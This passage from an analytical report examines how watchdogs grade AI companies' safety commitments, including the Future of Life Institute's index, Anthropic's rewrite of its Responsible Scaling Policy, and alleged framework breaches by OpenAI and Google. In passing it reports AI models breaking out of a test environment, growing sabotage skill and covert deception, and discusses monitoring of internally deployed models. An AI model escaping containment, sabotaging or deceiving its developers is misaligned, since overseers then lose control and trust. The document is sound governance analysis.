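A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, so the 11 companies that scored zero may still be guarding their models. The companies had promised to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, but not to publish proof that they were keeping their other commitments. They also have a good reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed account could help a thief.

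Some companies got zeros even though they had published quite a lot. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises in which staff attacked its AI systems to find weaknesses, but it got no point because the researchers couldn't tell whether the exercises covered the risks named in the promise. Anthropic described access controls in its policy but lost a point because it did not specifically say that they applied to model weights.

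A point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise, either. OpenAI earned one by describing a service that manages access to its model weights, but no outsider checked how well the service worked. These scores mainly measure how well a company has documented its conduct. A zero shows only that outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its promise, so a critic who accuses it of breaking one needs other evidence.

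We also can't tell from the scores whether the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven original signatories averaged 69 percent and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. They suggest companies should report what they have done about each promise within, say, six months of making it. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its promises to its actions.

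### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than promises and relies on expert judgement. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, was still the latest on the institute's website in early December. Staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, safety tests and a 35-question survey that five of the nine companies answered. They sorted the evidence for the 37 indicators into six areas.

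Each of the seven reviewers then gave the companies a letter grade in the areas that matched their expertise. The Future of Life Institute averaged the reviewers' grades in each area, then averaged the six results to get an overall score. It sets no weights for the indicators within an area and keeps individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't work out which facts led to a grade.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Score (maximum 4.3) | Information sharing | Existential safety |
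|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

These grades come from the index's table. Its text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but OpenAI scored 2.28, below the 2.3 minimum for that grade.

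Companies scored worst on existential safety, where none got more than a D+. This area covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability, its monitoring of models used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. The reviewers found that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy, and gave them credit mostly for research.

Stuart Russell, one of the reviewers, has used the companies' own estimates of the danger to show how far they fall short of the safety standard he wants. He wanted proof that they could reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, which he said was the requirement for nuclear reactors. "Instead, they admit the risk could be one in ten," or even one in three, he wrote (quoted in Davies, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'*). Russell could not have made this comparison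 if the companies had denied the danger.

Four companies' grades fell between the two editions, one rose and three stayed the same. The falls don't necessarily mean that conduct got worse, because the institute had added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, and one new reviewer had joined the panel. OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may also reflect a very small drop in its score.

### Credit for warning the public

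One indicator covers how openly a company talks about extreme risk. Reviewers consider how often, how specifically and how prominently the company and its leaders raise the possibility of a catastrophe. The indicator covers only public statements, excluding safety frameworks and technical papers. The institute includes it on the grounds that developers know their models better than anyone and that their warnings can help governments and the public prepare.

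The indicator does reward words, though probably not by much. It is one of ten indicators in one of six areas. If reviewers gave all ten equal weight, a company that went from an F to an A on this indicator would raise its overall score by

4 ÷ (10 × 6) ≈ 0.07

This would be enough to give OpenAI a C+, but Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is more than five times as large. However, reviewers can give the indicator more weight without anyone outside the panel knowing.

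Companies whose leaders warn of catastrophic risk do not reliably get good grades. Elon Musk told jurors in 2026 that AI "could kill us all", yet xAI got a failing grade. Z.ai's chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and his company's grade fell. Meta's leaders played down the danger for years, and Meta came fourth. Anthropic, which warns most consistently, did get the best grade for information sharing, but it was also the only company that published both its models' standing instructions and a description of how the models should behave. The institute's staff pointed out to reviewers that Anthropic had weakened its commitments while sharpening its warnings.

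Two other indicators in the same area are harder to defend. One records whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute itself organised. The other records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company that opposes a prohibition could fairly object to losing marks for disagreeing with the institute.

Rewarding a promise is also more useful than rewarding a warning, because watchdogs can later check whether the promise was kept. The institute could grade what leaders say separately from what their companies do, which would make any gap easy to see.

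### Objections to the index

Mistral, which came last, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the index penalises open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It said its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that outsiders can examine an open model. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everybody is itself a risk.

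The objection has some force. A company that gives its model away can't monitor every user or stop customers from removing safeguards, and the index covers protection against such changes. Outside researchers can also study an open model without the developer's permission. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy. The case for testing before release is also stronger for an open model, because the company can't take back copies people have downloaded.

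Axios raised a different concern, that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might not want existential safety to count for a sixth of the grade. But leaving it out would not change the grades much. Anthropic's score would rise to about 2.9, a B-, OpenAI would get a C+, and Google DeepMind would still have a C.

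### The Seoul tracker

A missing document means more when the company promised to publish it. The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to do so by February 2025.

The Midas Project (2025) published its results that month in the Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten of the 16 companies had failed to publicly fulfil every part of the commitment. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. The group also found that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete across the industry, including at OpenAI and Microsoft.

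METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, another list from around that time, helps to separate missing frameworks from weak ones. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its list includes frameworks from ten of the 16 companies, counting a draft from xAI, which leaves six without one. It is hard to argue that those six kept their promise. But a poor grade for a published framework is an outsider's judgement of its quality, and the company may disagree.

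By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic and Meta had published theirs and said they had put most of the contents into practice. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still working on it. The institute relied partly on the companies' own survey answers to judge whether they followed their frameworks.

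### Grading the frameworks themselves

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the promises themselves rather than the companies' record of keeping them. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria to compare 12 frameworks with practices adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

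Earlier proposals had used broader standards. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* suggested grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria, including robustness. Stelling and colleagues thought such criteria identified important qualities but did not specify what a company would have to do to meet them.

Anthropic's framework got the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere's the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated that a framework matching the best company on each criterion would score 51 percent, using only practices that companies had already adopted.

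| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Deciding who is responsible and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest in the last row, perhaps because companies can borrow ways of organising oversight from other industries. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic's included something like an executive in charge of risk. Thresholds are a harder problem, and even the best practices combined scored only 28 percent on them. Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks included words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but no way to measure them.

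Most companies also left themselves room to decide later, writing that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues accept that this flexibility may be sensible when the technology is uncertain, but it makes it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will do or prove that it broke its word. They concluded that the frameworks may work better for improving risk management internally than for helping outsiders hold a company to account. Regulators can't easily enforce such wording under California's SB 53.

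Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores for AI companies are not surprising. The scores also don't measure what companies do in practice. A company may be more careful than a poor framework requires, or it may ignore a good one.

This explains how Anthropic could score 80 percent for its White House promises and only 34 percent for its safety framework. In the White House study, it got credit for showing it had taken any reasonable step towards a loosely worded promise. The framework study applied a much stricter standard. Neither figure measures the share of promises that Anthropic has kept.

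Anthropic ranks first or close to first on every scorecard described here, but the scorecards are not fully independent of each other. The Future of Life Institute takes its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and uses some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers decide the grades and gave Anthropic's framework a B-.

### Whether scoring changes conduct

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He also said that more than half of them had answered the latest survey, whereas at first there was almost no interest. As the institute's chair, Tegmark has a reason to think that the index works. Answering a survey also takes little effort, and xAI skipped this one after answering earlier ones.

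A better test is whether companies fixed the specific faults reviewers found. Davies reported the main criticisms in the Winter 2025 edition, and the Summer 2026 edition shows what happened over the next six months or so.

| Company | Criticism in Winter 2025 | Position in Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Had stopped experiments that measure how far a model helps people do harm | No company ran such experiments on the models assessed |
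| OpenAI | Unclear thresholds and too little independent oversight | Reviewers still wanted measurable thresholds, and leaders could overrule the safety advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | Paid its outside evaluators, which made them less independent | Still paid them |
| Meta | Needed to explain its methods and share stronger evaluations | Had a more detailed framework and had done more evaluations |
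| xAI | Narrow framework that did not make clear when safeguards would apply | Still had no procedure linking its thresholds to decisions about release |
| Z.ai | Needed to publish a full framework | Still had none |
| DeepSeek | Lacked basic safety documents | Still had no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | Needed better results on safety tests | Results were better than one reviewer had expected |

Only Meta clearly improved on the point reviewers had criticised, though Alibaba Cloud may have too. Meta had also changed the leadership of its AI work in 2025, so the index may not have caused its improvement. Six months is a short time, and some companies may have made changes they did not publish. But the four leading American companies weakened their promises to pause despite the grades.

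OpenAI and Google DeepMind responded publicly to the Winter 2025 edition. In statements to Davies, they defended their existing work and did not promise to fix any particular fault.

Companies that improved their frameworks may have been responding more to the law than to the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. To separate the two influences, a researcher would need similar companies that faced the same laws but that nobody had graded. This may be impossible because there are so few frontier developers, and most are already on several scorecards.

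Studies of other industries have had more companies to compare. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), the management scholars Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied how several hundred companies reacted to environmental ratings produced for investors. Companies that got poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others. The effect was strongest in heavily regulated industries and among companies that could improve cheaply.

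This encouraging result may not carry over to AI. Chatterji and Toffel could judge improvement by the companies' toxic emissions, whereas most of the evidence about AI companies is what they choose to publish. The easiest way for an AI company to raise its score is often to write a better document. Pausing a release would be much harder and might not earn it any points on the White House scorecard.

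Ratings can also work by giving people outside a company information they can use. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Kogen of the 2018 Corporate Accountability Index, which rated technology and telecommunications companies on how well they respected users' rights. Kogen examined internal documents and interviewed people at 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and found that the index helped social movements by giving them clear, newsworthy information. An AI company may ignore a bad grade but find it harder to ignore a regulator or large customer who has read it.

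## Promises that companies rewrote

A scorecard rates a company's promises as they stand on one date. To find out what the company used to promise, a watchdog has to compare the company's current safety framework with earlier versions. This takes little work and no inside information, and the company can hardly dispute the result because it wrote both texts. But the comparison can't show whether the company followed either version.

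### How to compare versions

A watchdog can do it like this:

1. Save every version, from the company's own archive or from a service that stores dated copies of web pages.
2. Put the old and new wording side by side. Some companies publish a "redline", a copy that marks each addition and deletion.
3. Check whether a missing promise has moved to another document or come back in weaker words.
4. Compare the date of the change with other dates, such as the release of a model that the old wording would have affected.
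5. Read the company's explanation and see whether it covers everything that has changed.

Anthropic (2026) keeps an archive of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it first published in September 2023, with dated notes on each revision. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists changes to the policy since the previous report. But in May 2026 the archive had redlines for several small revisions and none for version 3.0, the largest revision. In the changelog, Anthropic called that version a "comprehensive rewrite" and referred readers to an announcement, but anyone who wanted a full list of what had been removed had to compile it themselves.

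The timing of a change can matter as much as its wording. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and had promised to work out the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, saying that the promise added needless complexity. In May it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, by which point the original promise would have required tests for ASL-4. A watchdog that read only the current version would not have known to ask for those tests.

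Companies sometimes change a commitment after failing to meet it. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of its policy extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic said the shorter deadline had led to rushed testing, which may well be true, and it deserves credit for reporting the delay. But a company that extends each deadline it misses can appear to keep its commitments while weakening them.

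### What Anthropic used to promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last before the rewrite. Anthropic described it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. For instance, if a model became able to give serious help to a state weapons programme, Anthropic would need much stronger protection for its model weights, and would have to pause if it couldn't provide it.

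*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces an exception to Anthropic's pause commitment through successive versions of the policy. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of its risk thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would also press the US government to act. Many readers probably missed the exception because it was in a footnote, but the pause commitment had depended on competitors for 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

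### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic divided its old promises into measures it would take regardless of what competitors did, and recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
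| Pausing | No training or release of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, with an exception for competitors | Delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safeguards that it has yet to match |
| Basic chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Protecting model weights from state-backed thieves | Required once models became capable enough | Recommended to the industry |
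| AI that does AI research | A written case that the risk was acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | No such case promised, and a higher threshold |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Included | Left out |
| Reports | Reports on models' abilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, covering public models and some internal ones |
| Future safeguards | Largely undefined | A public Roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

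The remaining promises to delay are narrow. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained. If Anthropic had two close competitors, one careful and one reckless, neither promise would apply and it would not have to delay. Anthropic also warns that it often won't know enough about competitors to tell whether a promise applies. A watchdog would know even less, and could hardly ever prove a breach.

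The Risk Reports give outsiders more information. Anthropic must use them to explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If its case depends heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company accountable, must approve the report. Anthropic must also say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But version 3.0 required an outside review only if Anthropic decided that a report covered a model above the two-years-in-one threshold and that it had cut so much from the report that readers couldn't judge its conclusions.

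### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Anthropic mainly argues that one company can't make AI safe by stopping alone, because if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful will set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that federal politics had turned against regulation, and that some safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible without government help.

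Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, gives the fullest defence of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and says he never expected them to make a company pause on its own. He hoped that companies would prepare safeguards in time to avoid embarrassment, and that legislators would copy what worked.

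Karnofsky thinks this succeeded with ASL-3. Meeting that standard required departments across the company to cooperate on filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts they would have managed it without the policy. But the next levels would have required protection against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need this within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could provide it in time only by pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

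If staff declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic's policy would require the company to stop or slow down. Karnofsky therefore felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to judge that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but he believed that the pressure was distorting its assessment of risk, and that staff would find it easier to be honest if less depended on the answer.

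Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. Anthropic had adopted ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. He calls this the "grey zone", and thinks a company that paused there would look alarmist while its competitors recruited staff and raised money. He accepts that a company might be right to pause alone in some circumstances, but doesn't trust anyone to specify them in advance.

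Anthropic could have kept the promise until it needed to use the exception. Karnofsky thought this would teach other companies to drop such promises as soon as they became a nuisance. He preferred to make the change early and explain it.

### The critics' answer

Many readers thought Karnofsky was describing a broken promise. In replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had said that the policy bound the company. The employees had explicitly invited the critic to hold Anthropic to it. Another wrote "That's not how commitments work," arguing that a company hasn't made a commitment if it can change it at any time. A third said that people had relied on the promise when making career decisions.

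Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what, and that his own earlier writing had mentioned escape clauses. But he conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

Critics can also use his account of the pressure on staff to argue that, if employees have a strong reason to find a model safe, the company could let somebody else decide. Anthropic instead kept the decision and reduced its consequences. Staff may now be more candid about danger, but the company no longer has to stop when they report it.

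Other critics wanted Anthropic to campaign harder for laws that would bind everyone. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies", but one reader complained that he said so in only one sentence, two-thirds of the way through a very long post. Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, an AI governance research group, also thought Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own argument implied.

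They nevertheless came to accept the rewrite, after first reacting negatively. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. In exchange, they would have liked some promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum number of staff for the Roadmap's goals or a board vote before the release of very capable models. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own promises without adopting the Risk Reports.

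### The threshold nine months later

The two-years-in-one threshold reused a measure from the higher of Anthropic's two old thresholds for AI research, which was one of those that Karnofsky said would have forced a pause. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 3.4, excludes cases in which AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors keep the overall pace constant or slowing. This version was still in force on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

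METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 2 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for progress sped up by AI. According to the news briefing *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026), Gizmodo compared versions of the filing and found that the one dated 26 October did not contain this sentence. On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, noted that Anthropic based this on future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold.

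A similar finding about a particular model could have stopped development under the old policy, but under the new one it mainly calls for closer monitoring, security research and published reports. Anthropic still delayed training its next model, which somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that a company can be cautious without binding itself in advance. But Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and if it had carried on, no watchdog could have accused it of breaking a promise to pause.

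### A second document for the law

California can't directly enforce the RSP, the policy that Anthropic rewrote. Anthropic cited the RSP when it endorsed SB 53, as an example of the practices the law would formalise. On 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It was the first major AI company to publish its compliance plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic said the new document would meet its legal duties, while the RSP would remain voluntary and might go further than the law.

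The compliance framework covers a broader range of risks than version 3.0 of the RSP, including cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But Gallagher, presenting the Midas Project's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that the framework requires much less. She writes that it sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance because the rules are so easy to follow.

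Having two documents makes a watchdog's job harder, because SB 53 binds Anthropic only to the legal framework and not to the RSP. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in the RSP, the Attorney General would probably have to show that the company had made a misleading statement, which is harder than showing that it broke a rule. The duty to publish and justify material changes also covers only the legal framework. Anthropic announced and explained version 3.0 of the RSP because its own policy required it to publish changes, but a company without such a policy might say nothing.

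In December, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies couldn't "quietly" abandon their transparency practices. Two months later, the company publicly gave up its pause commitment. SB 53 didn't prevent this because it doesn't require such a commitment.

There are good reasons to keep the documents separate. California's definition of catastrophic risk differs from Anthropic's, and other governments have their own requirements. A company that risks a fine for every promise may also promise less, as in the models where companies go silent to avoid punishment. But the public may give Anthropic credit for the fuller document when a court could hold it only to the thinner one. A watchdog can guard against this by printing the two side by side and marking which promises the state can enforce.

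### Other companies' clauses about competitors

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies of this kind. Anthropic's three largest American competitors all gave themselves some room to relax their safeguards in 2025:

- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the measures in its Frontier Safety Framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.
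- Meta, also in February 2025, set its thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already offered the same help, Meta's might not count as dangerous.
- OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge the change publicly, to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and to stay more protective than that competitor.

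OpenAI's clause is the easiest for a watchdog to use, because OpenAI would breach it by making a change without publicly acknowledging it. Google DeepMind's clause contains no such test.

Together, these clauses let one careless company release the others from their promises, though each clause may be reasonable on its own. Each company that relaxes gives the next another excuse. When Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened their promises to pause, some cited competitors, according to the Future of Life Institute. Its reviewers wrote that the "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute found the same condition in the companies' recent calls for a pause, since none had committed to stopping first.

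In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", as Gallagher recalls. They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not keep supporting a company whose promises reduced their returns, so even a company founded to promote safety would have to behave like any other.

The prediction has a date, so it is better evidence of foresight than the "I told you so" remarks that followed version 3.0. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, reminded people that he had called Anthropic's policy empty, a reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* had to ask where he had said so beforehand.

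Hermle and Leicht were right about the pause, though "easily" overstates it, since Karnofsky spent a year arguing for the change. Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 safeguards, which it says it can provide at a reasonable cost. Keeping the promises it could afford fits Hermle and Leicht's prediction, but it fits equally well with Karnofsky's view that only achievable goals do any good.

### When a rewritten promise is a broken one

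Strictly speaking, Anthropic did not break its pause commitment. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it published the new version on the day it took effect. There is no evidence that it had already trained a model the old version prohibited. A watchdog that accused Anthropic of violating its policy by adopting version 3.0 would be wrong, and would make its other accusations easier to dismiss.

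Ordinarily, the person who receives a promise decides whether to release the person who made it. The public had no say in Anthropic's decision, and neither did people who had joined or supported the company because of what its employees told them. Anthropic had benefited from their trust for more than two years. It seems fair to call version 3.0 both an honest correction of the policy and a breach of the assurances employees had given about it.

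Under its Seoul commitment, which it can't revise alone, Anthropic must not develop or deploy a model whose risks it can't keep below its thresholds. If it goes ahead with such a model because its competitors have, it will break that commitment, even if version 3.0 allows the model.

A company that changes a threshold just as it is about to reach it should expect suspicion, however good its reasons. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the lower of its thresholds for AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to argue in writing that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its policy. It had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, so the public lost less than it might seem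 from the dates.

Anthropic announced version 3.0 and put it into effect on the same day, and SB 53 does not require advance notice of changes to the legal framework. If companies had to publish a draft a month beforehand, staff and critics could object while the board could still change its mind. The draft should mark every change and give a reason for each promise withdrawn. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not explain why it left out radiological and nuclear weapons.

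Outsiders should also be able to test a company's reason for rewriting a promise. A company that blames its competitors could say which safeguard they lack, what it would lose by providing that safeguard alone, and what would have to happen before it restored the promise. Anthropic has done part of this by describing situations in which it would delay.

What the company offers instead also matters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of past goals, so readers can check whether the company lowered one before declaring success. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a system for finding weaknesses in its own filters, nearly three months ahead of schedule, though it judged the result itself. In April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, so not every revision since February has loosened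 the policy.

Karnofsky would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a promise is bad. That approach would suit a research plan, but people rely on a promise so that they don't have to argue the merits again whenever it becomes hard to keep. A company that wants to withdraw a promise should have to make the case for doing so.

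## Alleged breaches of safety frameworks

Anthropic openly withdrew the promise it no longer wanted to keep, whereas watchdogs have accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI of releasing models without keeping promises that were still in their safety frameworks. The Midas Project has made this accusation in all four cases below.

A watchdog tests an alleged breach by comparing one clause of the framework with what the company did. Most clauses contain a condition and a duty, so the watchdog has to establish that the condition was met and that the company didn't do its duty. It needs the version of the framework that was in force when the company released the model, and the system card (or model card), which is the report on abilities and safety tests that a company publishes with a model. The watchdog should read the whole framework, since an exception may come several pages after the rule.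 It should also ask the company for an explanation, which may reveal tests that nobody outside knew about.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the abilities that OpenAI tracks, the risks they create and the safeguards they require. A model is "High" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The framework then requires strong security, protection against misuse by outsiders, and protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". This last safeguard protects against a model that works against its developers while their own staff are using it.

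That column does not make the requirement depend on how long the model can work alone. The column on risks does mention long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It describes how a model that could get around OpenAI's monitoring might, "in conjunction with" such autonomy, undermine the company's other protections.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The company called this a precaution, because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its cyber tests and OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the High level. In one test, the model completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for its predecessor. OpenAI had spent five months monitoring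 how its staff used such models, but not in real time. It conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to satisfy the formal safeguards report described in its framework.

The Midas Project said that OpenAI had triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards but had not met it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any confusion about the rule before releasing the model. It also doubted that OpenAI could prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

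OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model with High cyber capability also had long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. Those experts included its Safety Advisory Group, the company leaders who oversee the framework. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy.

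The critics have the better argument about the wording, because the safeguards column contains the requirement but not the phrase that OpenAI relies on. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, saw no ambiguity, and according to Gallagher, neither did the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz or the AI safety researcher Steven Adler. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an April 2025 blog post by a writer with no stake in this dispute, summarised the rule as the critics do but added the word "probably".

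Other parts of the framework support both readings. OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the arguments it might use to show that a misaligned model could not do severe harm. This suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a report on its safeguards instead of treating it as a reason not to write one. But in its entry on long-range autonomy, OpenAI says it will require a report on misalignment if a model is High in any category, and that entry would make more sense if the duty to report depended on autonomy.

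Public documents don't establish how autonomous the model was. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers watched the model make progress over tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Apollo Research, another outside tester, found low rates of covert deception but much greater skill at sabotage. It warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model is unable to do, and OpenAI's defence was an argument of that kind.

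OpenAI also didn't say how many employees were using the model, so outsiders can't confirm that its internal deployment was "large-scale". Fortune (2026) reported that in July, the month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, experts again questioned whether it had properly implemented the same safeguard.

### Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google DeepMind assesses the risks of every new frontier model when it first releases the model to outsiders. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), it also promised to assess any later version with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", explaining that such a change might undermine its earlier reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. Google's own tests determine whether a version qualifies. The clause doesn't specify how big an increase has to be or require Google to publish the assessment.

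On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* notes that the test's organisers verified Deep Think's score. Google gave the update to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan and to selected researchers, engineers and businesses, but published no safety results with it.

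Calvin wrote that it "seems nuts if they just didn't do" a system card, given the "dramatic jump in capabilities". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

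A week after the update, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own model card. Mowshowitz wrote in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Deep Think was a way of running this new model. Gallagher therefore accuses Google of giving users an unannounced frontier model for seven days while citing tests of the previous model. According to Mowshowitz, Google's corrected position was that the improvement did not technically trigger the framework, but that it had tested the update anyway and would share the results.

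The reasoning scores support Gallagher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1 percent without Deep Think, so the new model accounts for most of the improvement over Gemini 3 Pro:

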